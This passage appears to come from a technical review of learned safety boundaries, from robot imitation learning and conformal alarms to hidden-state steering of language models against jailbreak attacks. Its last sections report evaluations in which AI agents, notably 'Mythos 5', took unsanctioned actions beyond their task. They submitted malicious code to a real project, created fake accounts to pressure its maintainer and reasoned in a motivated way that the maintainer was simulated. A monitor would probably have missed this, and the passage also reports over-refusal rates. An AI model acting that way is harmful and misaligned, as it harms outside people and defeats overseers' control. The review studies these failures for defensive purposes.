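The penalty helps, but many violations remain, and the agent achieved little on the last two tasks. An older method, VICRL, reached a cost of 5.5 on the circling task with about the same reward. SafeQIL also needs to practise the task during training, and nothing stops it from breaking the rules then.

In *DexDICE*, Seo, Shyn and colleagues (2026) train only on recordings and try to forbid unfamiliar behaviour outright. They collect some demonstrations that are safe but may be slow, others that are fast but may be unsafe, and a larger unlabelled set. The policy should imitate the fast demonstrators as closely as possible while using only combinations of state and action that the safe demonstrators might have produced. How often the safe demonstrators did something doesn't matter, so their slow driving need not slow the policy down.

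Seo and colleagues use a classifier to score every state-action pair, and they accept pairs that score above a threshold. They set the threshold so that it rejects a chosen share of the safe demonstrations, 1% in their main tests. An ideal classifier would give unsafe pairs a score of zero, because the safe demonstrators never produce them. If the real classifier's scores are never off by more than 0.05 and the threshold is 0.1, no unsafe pair can pass. They use this argument to prove that, with high probability over the training data, an ideal policy that uses only accepted pairs never enters the unsafe region.

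The assumptions are demanding. Everything in the support of the safe demonstrations must really be safe, and the limit on the classifier's error must hold everywhere, including at unsafe pairs that the recordings barely cover. The trained policy also differs from the ideal one because it gives every action some probability. It helps to check each action against the threshold before the robot takes it, but the robot can still reach a state where no action passes, as in aisle A.

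With ten safe and ten fast demonstrations per task, DexDICE kept its average cost within a set limit on 31 of 38 simulated tasks. On 19 of those 31, it earned the highest reward of any method that stayed within the limit. A method that also copied how often the safe demonstrators took particular actions stayed within the limit on 32 tasks but earned the highest reward on only 9. The limits allowed some violations, so staying within them does not show that the promise of zero violations holds.

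A real wheeled robot trained with DexDICE reached its goal in all ten trials without coming too close to an obstacle. It took 17 seconds on average, compared with 36 for a robot that imitated only the safe runs. With no failures in ten trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 26%.

### An alarm with a known miss rate

*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) bounds false acceptance without assuming anything about the shape of the boundary, but the method needs examples of failure. A person watches runs of a robot, often in simulation, and stops a run when it becomes unsafe. The last state of a stopped run is an error state. Later, an alarm sounds whenever the robot comes within a distance *r* of a recorded error state.

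The method chooses *r* by conformal prediction, which sets thresholds by ranking examples. Suppose there are *m* error states. Measure the distance from each one to the nearest of the others and sort these *m* distances. To miss at most a share *ε* of future errors, set *r* to the *k*-th smallest distance, where

*k* = (*m* + 1)(1 − *ε*), rounded up.

To see why this works, suppose we add the next error state to the collection and measure all *m* + 1 distances again. If it comes from the same process as the others, its distance is equally likely to have any rank. The chance that this distance is among the *k* smallest is therefore at least *k*/(*m* + 1), which is at least 1 − *ε*. Adding the new state cannot lengthen the other distances, so an *r* calculated without it is large enough.

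There are only *m* distances to choose from, so *k* can't exceed *m*, which means *ε* must be at least 1/(*m* + 1). Other ways of scoring the examples have the same limit because, ignoring ties, the new error has probability 1/(*m* + 1) of being more extreme than all *m* known errors, and a threshold based on those errors can then miss it. A smaller miss rate requires a further assumption or an alarm that always sounds.

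To catch 95% of errors, the designer needs at least 19 examples of failure. With 18 examples, *k* would be 19, which is one more than the number of distances. To catch 99%, the designer needs at least 99 examples.

With 19 examples, *r* is the largest of the 19 distances, so one isolated error can make the alarm far too sensitive. With 39 examples, *k* is 38, so the largest distance no longer sets *r*. The guaranteed miss rate is also an average over the sets of errors the designer might have collected. In the simplest version of the method, where each example's score doesn't depend on the others, 19 examples leave about a 14% chance that the true miss rate is above 10%.

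All of this depends on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the old and new errors is equally likely. Independent runs of the same policy in the same environment satisfy it, but changing the policy can break it, even if the change is meant to make the robot safer.

Feldman and colleagues demonstrated this with a simulated quadcopter that crashed in 52% of runs. They recorded 25 crashes and set the alarm to miss at most 20% of crashes. Stopping each flight at the alarm reduced crashes to 4% of 50 runs. They then recalibrated the alarm to miss at most 10% and had the flight planner treat the alarm zone as an obstacle. The quadcopter still crashed in 36% of runs, because the planner steered it close to the edges of the real obstacles. In another version, the original planner stayed in control until its planned path entered the alarm zone, and a backup then steered towards an earlier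 safe flight. The quadcopter crashed in 6% of those runs.

The refund shop can't calibrate such an alarm from approvals, because the same calculation would then limit false refusals instead. But if the shop has kept records of the requests staff refused, it may already have 19 forbidden examples. The guarantee would then hold as long as forbidden requests kept arriving in the same way, which would no longer be true if fraudsters learned what sets off the alarm and changed their requests.

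### Asking about chosen cases

The shop can stop and ask when an alarm goes off, but the agent can also choose its questions in advance. Active level-set estimation does this for a quantity the designer can measure, such as the force on a robot's gripper. Alkis Gotovos and colleagues published a well-known version in 2013. A statistical model called a Gaussian process gives each untested point a range of plausible values, narrow near past measurements and wide elsewhere. The algorithm accepts a point if its whole range is above the required level and rejects it if the whole range is below. It then measures the undecided point whose range extends furthest on both sides of the level.

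Refund questions have yes-or-no answers, but choosing them well helps just as much. Suppose the shop knows its rule is L-shaped but not where the corner is. With amounts in cents and time in whole days, there are about 620,000 possible corners. The agent can ask about a refund of 100 dollars on day 30, then about one of 50 or 150 dollars on the same day, depending on the answer, and so on. After 15 such questions it knows the limit for late refunds. After five more, about 200-dollar refunds, it knows the last day on which the rule allows them. Twenty questions are enough because each one rules out about half the remaining possibilities.

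Questions work this well only when one of them splits the remaining rules fairly evenly. Suppose a class contains a rule *h* and, for each of the 620,031 possible requests, an alternative that differs from *h* only on that request. This class is about as large as the set of L-shaped rules, but if *h* is correct, each answer eliminates only one alternative, so the agent would have to ask about every request to be certain.

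The shop could decide that a rule with one arbitrary exception is too unlikely to worry about. That is reasonable for a rule that people apply by habit, but the answers haven't ruled out such an exception.

### Testing outwards from a known safe set

A manager can say whether a refund is permitted before anyone pays it, but trying a setting on a machine may be the only way to find out whether it is safe. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues introduced SafeOpt in 2015 for such cases. It starts from a few settings that the designer knows are safe and tests others only once the measurements so far show that they are safe too.

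For example, suppose a delivery robot must stop before it reaches an obstacle. The designer measures the distance left to the obstacle after the robot stops, with an error of at most 0.5 metres, and knows that each extra metre per second of speed reduces that distance by at most 2 metres. At 3 metres per second, the measurement is 4.5 metres, so at least 4 metres are left, and speeds up to 5 metres per second must be safe. At 5, the measurement is 2.5 metres, which extends the safe range to 6. At 6, it is 1.5 metres, which extends the range only to 6.5, because the steps shrink as the robot approaches its limit.

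The full SafeOpt algorithm uses a Gaussian process to handle random measurement errors. It tests the most uncertain of the safe settings that might enlarge the safe set or be the best. If its assumptions about smoothness and noise are correct, then with high probability it never tries an unsafe setting. But if the smoothness assumption is wrong, for example because the robot's wheels suddenly lose their grip at 4.5 metres per second, the jump from 3 to 5 could cause a crash. SafeOpt also can't reach a safe region that lies beyond an unsafe one.

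The refund rule is a poor fit for this method, because staff's answers give no measurement that shrinks as the limit approaches.

### Learning from pushes in the right direction

People often find it easier to correct a robot than to answer questions about imaginary cases. *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses corrections that give a direction, such as "left", but no distance. It assumes that the user's limit is a weighted sum of known features that must not rise above zero, and the robot learns the weights.

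The robot begins with a box of candidate weights. Its working estimate is the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the remaining region. When the user pushes it left, the robot infers that, on average, moving left improves the plan under the correct weights, counting both progress on the task and distance from the limit. It also infers that the current plan is still within the user's limit, since people usually intervene before something goes wrong. Each inference is a linear inequality, and together they cut away part of the region. Xie and colleagues prove that, with *r* weights, every correction removes at least 1/*r* of the region's volume.

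The number of corrections is therefore limited. For a simulated pendulum with two weights to learn, the box had an area of 64, and the user would accept any weights within 0.02 of the correct ones, an area of about 0.00126. Each correction at least halves the remaining region, so 16 are enough. (The paper prints a bound of 17.28, apparently because it leaves out a factor of π.) In 50 runs with simulated corrections, the method needed about 12 on average, while a method that also used the size of each correction needed about 240. For a robot arm with five weights to learn, the formula gives a bound of 69, and the method needed 25 to 30.

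The method can also detect that its hypothesis class is wrong, which a learner given only approvals cannot do. Xie and colleagues prove that if the correct weights lie outside the box, the remaining region shrinks towards the box's edge as corrections continue without end. In practice, the program stops after a fixed number of corrections and reports a problem if its estimate is very close to the edge. When the researchers gave the pendulum a box that excluded the correct weights, the estimate moved to the edge and the program stopped after seven corrections.

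This check would give a false alarm if the correct weights lay just inside the edge of the box. It might also miss a rule that depends on a feature nobody listed, such as whether a child is nearby. No weights are correct in that case, but corrections that seem to contradict each other could still shrink the region around a point well inside the box, where the check would not go off.

### When the concept itself has to change

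Questions and corrections extend the boundary one case at a time, and a conservative system refuses anything still outside it. In the AXRP episode on concept extrapolation, Stuart Armstrong argues that a capable system will need to extend its concepts on its own, because nobody will ever have perfect training data.

One of Armstrong's examples is a system that earns more reward for images of smiling people with "happy" written on them than for images of unsmiling people with "sad" written on them. During training, the face and the word always agree. Later the system learns to change the text, so the two can disagree. A conservative boundary would accept only smiling faces marked "happy". Armstrong wants the system to recognise that its reward could refer to the face or to the word, and to produce both candidates.

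An image has hundreds of features that could stop occurring together in this way, including every curve of every letter. Armstrong's team found that unlabelled images can show which of them do. This helps a designer because unlabelled cases are easy to collect. Suppose the refund shop starts to sell concert tickets. With its older goods, the shop could nearly always resell a recent purchase. But a ticket bought three days ago for last night's concert is a recent purchase that the shop can't resell. The shop can see this from its sales records, so it knows it needs to ask whether recency or resale matters.

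When nobody can answer, Armstrong suggests combining the candidates conservatively, for example by adding the logarithms of their values. Suppose one plan is worth 100 according to one candidate and 0.01 according to the other, while a second plan is worth 5 according to both. The logarithms add up to 0 for the first plan and about 3.2 for the second, so the system chooses the second. Armstrong calls this "more a placeholder than a full method", and it doesn't work when the candidates reward opposite things.

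The host, Daniel Filan, points out that opposites are easy to construct. For example, the data don't rule out that a person who wants a high bank balance will want a low one once the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length. Armstrong would ignore such a reversal unless there were some sign of it in the person's behaviour. This is the same kind of judgement as dismissing a refund rule with one arbitrary exception.

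Armstrong's evidence that concepts can extend well comes mostly from history. For example, he sees a fairly straight line from the statement that all men are created equal to votes for women, although the people who wrote it did not intend this. He also says that no theory shows that extrapolation must succeed or that it must fail, and he thinks this is mainly a question for experiments. Extrapolation can therefore suggest where a boundary might go, but it gives no limit on false acceptances.

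Sometimes the people in charge don't know where the boundary should go either. In *Beyond the human training distribution*, Armstrong imagines an AI chief executive that has learned to maximise its company's share price from examples of good and bad business decisions. It makes semi-sentient teddy bears, partly from cloned human brain tissue, and gives prototypes to the shareholders. The government bans further production and the company closes, but the shareholders now own the only bears in existence, which bring them status and are excellent companions. The AI had planned all of this, and it broke no law.

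Armstrong designed the case to be neither clearly good nor clearly bad. He says he would need to think more and know more, for instance about whether the bears can suffer, and could decide either way. Someone who answers a question about the bears is forming a new view, which may depend on whether they think first of pets or of human tissue. A learner that records that answer as a demonstration treats a first impression as a settled part of the acceptable set.

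Refusing every such case would avoid the problem, but Armstrong doubts that a very capable system could refuse them all. Even a harmless plan has side effects, such as hiring somebody who spends their salary on making the bears, and the system would have to decide which side effects to prevent. A refund agent has fewer side effects to consider. If the managers disagree about refunds for a rescheduled concert, the agent can hold those requests until they agree on a policy.

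## Judging learned boundaries in language models and agents

An agent can hold a doubtful request only if something checks each decision before the agent carries it out. A car's state is a few numbers, such as position and speed, and physics determines how they change. A language model has no obvious equivalent of that state or those physical laws, so a designer has to choose what to check.

### What takes the place of state and dynamics

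Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026), in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, treat a deployed model as the kind of system that control theorists study. The state *s*ₜ contains everything that affects later behaviour, including the conversation so far, the model's internal activations and the condition of its tools. An action *a*ₜ can be a token (a word or part of one), a whole reply, or a tool call such as paying a refund. The next state is

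*s*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *ξ*ₜ),

where *ξ*ₜ is anything the model doesn't control, such as the customer's next message. An action is admissible if the next state is in the safe set whatever *ξ*ₜ turns out to be.

In practice, designers put a boundary on one part of this state. If that part is the text, the dynamics are simple, because each step adds one token to the end. But no formula separates harmful text from harmless text, so designers usually have another model judge it, often after the first model has finished writing.

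A boundary on the hidden state can act before the model chooses its next token. A hidden state is a list of numbers, often thousands, that the network computes at an intermediate layer. Changing these numbers changes what the model writes. However, nobody can read harm directly from them, and how they change from one token to the next depends on the whole network.

An agent's tool calls often matter most. A program can stop a call before it has any effect, but the effect depends on the world outside the model.

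### A polytope of permitted hidden states

In *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, Chen, As and Krause (2025) put the boundary in the model's hidden state. Their method, Safety Polytope (SaP), was inspired by the work of Lindner and colleagues, who proved that policies inside the convex hull of safe demonstrators' feature averages are safe. But the number of steps in Lindner and colleagues' algorithm for finding the hull grows as *n*^(*d*/2), where *n* is the number of examples and *d* is the number of features. Two of the models Chen and colleagues tested have 4,096 features, so the exponent would be 2,048.

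They therefore train a classifier on hidden states from text that people or programs have labelled safe or unsafe. This makes the method practical, but it no longer learns from permitted examples alone, and the proof about the hull no longer applies.

The classifier converts a hidden state into a list of features **f** and accepts it if

*φ*ₖ · **f** ≤ *ξ*ₖ for every *k*.

Each inequality confines the permitted region to one side of a flat face, and together the faces enclose a polytope. Training pushes safe examples inside every face by a margin, and each unsafe example outside a face that the algorithm assigns to it. If the model's hidden state leaves the polytope during generation, the program moves it towards the nearest state inside, and the network continues from the result. The program takes only a few approximate steps, so the state may still be outside after the last one.

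Chen and colleagues trained SaP on the three most effective types of attack against each model and tested it on nine. Each attack was a prompt designed to make the model produce harmful text. The attack success rate fell from 12.9% to 0.3% for Llama2-7B, from 55.8% to 3.3% for Ministral-8B, and from 27.6% to 11.8% for Qwen2-1.5B. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, hardly changed, but the steered models, especially Ministral, could produce incoherent text under many attacks.

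They also steered with an ordinary neural network classifier. On Llama2 it classified 97.3% of test examples correctly, compared with 91.2% for the polytope, yet it protected the model less well. A likely reason is that accuracy measures how well the classifier sorts existing examples, whereas steering searches for a new hidden state that the classifier accepts, and can find one that it accepts wrongly.

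Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they lack a rigorous theory of the method. Known results on how many examples a learner needs to find a polytope rely on strong assumptions that are hard to check in a language model.

### How BarrierSteer learns and steers

*Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, February 2026) introduced BarrierSteer, which replaces the flat faces with curved ones and treats the classifier as a control barrier function. The training data are a model's replies to harmful and harmless prompts, with one label per reply. The program runs the model on each reply, records the hidden state at every token, and gives every token the reply's label. An unsafe reply of 200 tokens therefore supplies 200 unsafe examples, even if its opening sentence is harmless.

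Small neural networks *b*₁ to *b*_K then learn to score hidden states, where a score of at least zero means safe. Training minimises a weighted sum of two losses:

- *L*_safe adds up max(0, −*b*ₖ(*h*)) over all safe hidden states *h* and all *k*, so it charges for every score below zero on a safe example.
- *L*_unsafe adds up max(0, minₖ *b*ₖ(*h*) + *ε*) over all unsafe hidden states, so it charges unless at least one score is −*ε* or lower.

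Unlike Robey and colleagues' method for robots, BarrierSteer doesn't train on the barrier condition, because it assumes that the filter can move the hidden state in any direction by any amount. Under this assumption, keeping the system inside the boundary is easy, so the main question is whether the boundary is in the right place.

During generation, the program compares the current hidden state *h*ₜ with the previous one. If a score is below zero, it looks for the change *u* that is closest to the model's own change, *h*ₜ − *h*ₜ₋₁, and satisfies

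∇*b*ₖ(*h*ₜ) · *u* + *αb*ₖ(*h*ₜ) ≥ 0 for every *k*.

It then replaces *h*ₜ with *h*ₜ₋₁ + *u*. The number *α* sets the strength of the correction, and the main tests used 0.01.

For example, suppose a single score rises by 1 for each unit the hidden state moves in some direction, and the model's next step would take the score from 1 to −2. With *α* = 0.01, the condition becomes *u* − 0.02 ≥ 0, so the filter replaces a fall of 3 with a rise of 0.02, and the score ends at 1.02. If the score had started at −1 and the next step would still have taken it to −2, it would end at −0.98, which is still unsafe. The condition requires a violation to shrink by only about 1% per token, so halving it could take about 69 tokens. The filter's effect probably comes mostly from cancelling moves towards the unsafe region.

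To avoid solving an optimisation problem at every token, the default version merges all the scores into one:

*B*(*h*) = −(1/*κ*) ln(the sum of all e^(−*κb*ₖ(*h*))).

*B* is never higher than the lowest score, so if *B* is at least zero, every score is too. With 14 scores and *κ* = 100, *B* is at most 0.026 below the lowest score. The merged version has a simple formula for *u*. On Qwen2, this version adds 2.4 milliseconds to each token it corrects, compared with 191 for SaP with 100 optimisation steps.

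Tran and colleagues prove that the correction satisfies the barrier condition for *B*. If the hidden state followed the simple local model they assume, it would stay in the set where *B* is at least zero, or move back towards it. They don't claim that this model describes a whole reply, and they say that the guarantee holds for real harm only if the learned scores capture it. The theorem also doesn't bound the scores' errors between training examples. The covering argument could in principle bound them, but with 1,536 features, even two samples per feature would take 2¹⁵³⁶ points, about 10⁴⁶².

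### Familiar and unfamiliar attacks

Tran and colleagues trained BarrierSteer on 320 harmful behaviours from the HarmBench benchmark and tested it on 80 others. The training data included nine types of attack. They used a tenth type, which adapts to the defended model, only for testing. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded with no added defence, with SaP and with BarrierSteer.

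| Model | Nine attack types used in training | Adaptive attack, not used in training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5 / 8.0 / 0.0 | 70.0 / 67.3 / 53.0 |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2 / 23.9 / 0.8 | 74.0 / 70.0 / 19.6 |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1 / 6.9 / 1.3 | 72.0 / 76.0 / 1.6 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9 / 5.4 / 0.7 | 62.0 / 63.3 / 24.8 |

BarrierSteer nearly eliminated harmful replies to familiar attacks, even for behaviours it had not seen. It also helped against the unfamiliar attack, but more than half of the attempts on Gemma still succeeded, and the result varied widely between training runs. This attack was both new and optimised against the defence, so the test can't show how much each contributed to its success. A classifier judged whether each reply was harmful, so the results also depend on its accuracy.

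SaP did much worse here on Ministral than in Chen and colleagues' tests, where only 3.3% of attacks succeeded. The two papers used different training data and a different mix of attacks, and a designer whose mix differs from both should expect a different result.

New topics weakened the barriers less than the new attack did. In a separate test on Qwen2, Tran and colleagues trained one barrier for each of 14 categories of risk and tested each barrier on all 14. The share of harmful replies fell from 22.8% without a barrier to an average of 4.7% with one, so a barrier trained on one kind of harm also prevented many harmful replies of other kinds. Merging all 14 barriers reduced the share to 0.9%. New languages may be harder to handle than new topics. Ramnauth and colleagues list multilingual content among the areas that moderation classifiers may cover incompletely, because these classifiers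 learn fixed categories from a finite set of labelled examples.

A stronger correction gives more protection but causes more false refusals. On Qwen2, raising *α* from 0.01 to 1 cut the adaptive attack's success from 25% to 3%. But refusals of harmless prompts in XSTest, a test of overcaution, rose from 29% to 77%, and MMLU accuracy fell from 56% to 38%. Even at 0.01, Qwen2's accuracy on school mathematics problems was 13%, down from 25% without the filter. The other three models lost less than two percentage points on the same problems.

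### Keeping a distance from the threshold

Both methods let the hidden state sit right at the boundary, where a small error in the score turns an accepted state into a harmful one. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, propose a filter that keeps a clearance. They start from a toxicity score and a threshold *γ*, and define the clearance *h* as *γ* minus the toxicity of the last token's internal representation. An ordinary barrier function keeps *h* at or above 0. Theirs keeps it above a chosen margin *ε*, using a penalty such as

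*V*(*h*) = ln(*h*/(*h* − *ε*)),

which becomes infinite as *h* falls to *ε*. With *ε* = 0.1, *V* is about 0.4 at a clearance of 0.3 and 4.6 at 0.101. The filter makes *V* shrink towards its value at a target clearance *h*_c whenever it is higher than that. *V* therefore stays finite and *h* never reaches *ε*. Singh and colleagues prove the stronger result that *h* never falls below its starting value or *h*_c, whichever is lower.

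The theorem describes an idealised transformer, the type of network behind most language models, in which depth is continuous and the filter can adjust the first token by any amount. The toxicity score must be smooth, and the filter must keep some influence over it at every state the system visits. The starting state must also meet a condition: with a target of 0.3 and the settings in the simulation, a prompt that starts at a clearance of 0.15 qualifies only if its toxicity is already falling at about 0.10 per unit of time.

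Singh and colleagues simulated a model with two tokens, each a point on a circle. In 150 runs, the median closest approach to the threshold was 0.34 with the new filter and 0.08 with an ordinary barrier filter. Two runs with the new filter still broke the 0.1 margin, which they suspect happened because the simulation updated the filter at intervals, while the theorem assumes continuous updates. The new filter also used 56 times as much control effort. When they disturbed the adjustments by up to 0.1 in the worst direction, toxicity crossed the threshold in 18% of runs with the new filter and 55% with the ordinary one. They make no claims about deployed language models.

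The most useful part for a designer may be a short calculation about replacing one score with another. Suppose the filter uses a smooth score that is never more than 0.03 from the score of the classifier the designer trusts. A margin of 0.1 on the smooth score then guarantees a margin of 0.07 on the trusted one. Enlarging a learned forbidden zone to allow for errors in its edge works the same way. But a designer can measure the gap between two classifiers much more easily than the gap between a classifier and actual harm. If the trusted classifier gives a new kind of harmful text a toxicity of 0.05, the filter will accept it by a wide margin. Singh and colleagues take the classifier as given, but a real one would normally need labelled examples of toxic text.

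### From harmful text to unsanctioned actions

A model can also be trained to refuse without a filter. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether such training holds up in long agent tasks. They gave eight recent models 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges, each with a stated target. The models' deployed cybersecurity classifiers were off, so the test measured the models' own restraint. The researchers counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge, such as the maintainer of a public software project.

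Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The rates were 8% for Claude Opus 4.8, 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 1% for Opus 5 and 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 did not do so in any run. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) had reported in September that Astra took unsanctioned actions more often than the two earlier OpenAI models.

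A low rate is not always evidence of a good boundary. GPT-5.5's written reasons for holding back were mostly that the attack would be impractical, while Opus 5's were mostly that it was out of scope or harmful. A more capable successor to GPT-5.5 might overcome the practical obstacles. The newer Claude models also noted much more often that they might be in an alignment test, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement would carry over to real work. Astra's results are also uncertain, because its reasoning described its tool results as fabricated in 89% of runs.

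### When the answer is right and the action is wrong

The simulations followed a real incident. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, challenged Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, and the cybersecurity safeguards Anthropic uses for general releases were off. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports no real-world harm but calls the incident serious.

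In its reasoning, the model described the maintainer as part of the exercise. To test whether this belief explained the attack, Järviniemi and colleagues returned to the point just before it. Long tasks produce more text than a model can process at once, so the program periodically condenses the earlier work into a summary. The researchers added to this summary up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let Mythos 5 continue with simulated tools or asked it directly about the maintainer and the scope of the task.

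With about four additions, its answers described the attack as harmful and out of scope more often than not, but it still continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. The rate fell to 3 of 25 runs only when the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK". With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%.

One explanation is that the boundary failed to generalise. Training may have taught Mythos 5 to recognise harm in short questions but not in the middle of a long, difficult task. Its reasoning partly supports this, since it often claimed on poor grounds that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, though a person who uses such an assistant would have the same file. The researchers call this motivated reasoning, because all the clearly invalid arguments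 they found favoured the conclusion that let the task continue. Anthropic found a similar bias in other incidents, in which Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet.

The other explanation is that the model could judge the case correctly but did not act on that judgement. The extra evidence changed its answers but not its attack rate, which is hard to explain if the only problem was a mistaken belief about the maintainer. Across the models that attacked, only 11% to 57% of attacking runs contained any reasoning about real harm.

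The explicit ban complicates this second explanation, because it stopped the attack in 22 of 25 runs. Mythos 5 can therefore follow a limit during a task if somebody states it. It seems to have failed to infer the limit from the fact that this was a real, unrelated person. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training generalises differently to questions and to long tasks, but they didn't have the details of the training needed to test this.

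Whether to call this a failure to generalise depends on how the learned boundary is defined. The actions the model described as permitted were roughly the right ones once the facts were clear, but that description did not control what the model did. If the boundary is defined as the set of actions the model will actually take, it was badly wrong. A designer who deploys an agent relies on this second definition, but asking the model questions measures only what it describes as permitted.

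Six of the seven models in this experiment, including Mythos 5, often attacked in situations where they answered that attacking would cause harm. The size of this gap depended on the question, though. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of the gap in just three models.

A designer could ask a separate copy of the model about each action before the agent takes it, but that might not have been enough in this case. When asked before the researchers added their evidence, Mythos 5 usually didn't describe the attack as harmful and out of scope, and it called the maintainer simulated more often as the task went on. A checker that reads the agent's summary can repeat any mistakes in it. Järviniemi and colleagues note that in a similar incident at Anthropic, an offline monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning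 justified its actions. A checker is likely to do better with the original records and a written statement of the task's scope.

### What control theory adds, and where it fits badly

The incident supports Ramnauth and colleagues' main argument for borrowing from control theory, which is that detecting a violation does not prevent it. Even if a classifier labels an action harmful, the agent can still take it unless some rule removes it from the agent's options. They propose using one model to suggest actions and a separate observer that can reject them, with a safe fallback if it rejects every suggestion. They have used such observers for small talk, autism therapy at home and calming pupils in schools.

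Control theory is also concerned with what an action leads to. Suppose someone tells a support chatbot that nobody would care if they disappeared, and it kindly suggests getting some rest. A check for rudeness or dangerous content would pass this reply. But if the person needed urgent help and then leaves the conversation, the chatbot can no longer offer it, much as the car 30 metres from the wall can no longer stop in time. An observer that looks several steps ahead might reject the reply.

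The objections concern how much of the theory still applies to language models and agents. An admissible action must be safe for every possible *ξ*ₜ, which here includes anything a person might type or do next. Taken literally, this requirement could rule out every reply, so a designer has to make assumptions about users that a hostile user can violate. Fallbacks are also less dependable than they are for a car, which can often stop safely, because silence may be the worst response to someone in distress.

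The safe set is the weakest point. In one of Ramnauth and colleagues' examples, a reply to a frustrated user needs an empathy score of at least 0.50. A reply that scores 0.47 passes if the rule allows a shortfall of 0.05 and fails if it allows only 0.01. The scores are a program's estimates of empathy, not physical measurements such as the distance to an obstacle, so a reply could score well and still hurt the user. Ramnauth and colleagues accept that their framework gives no absolute guarantee, because the observer judges actions by approximate features of an uncertain state.

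The vocabulary fits best where the action is a tool call and the designer can write down the limit. AISI could have allowed Mythos 5 to connect only to the computers in the exercise. This rule would have blocked the attack on the maintainer whatever the model believed, as long as the model could not get around it. AISI has since stopped enabling internet access as standard in these tests, and writes that test environments must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected. But a chatbot still has to rely on a learned score, because nobody can list every harmful reply to a person in distress.
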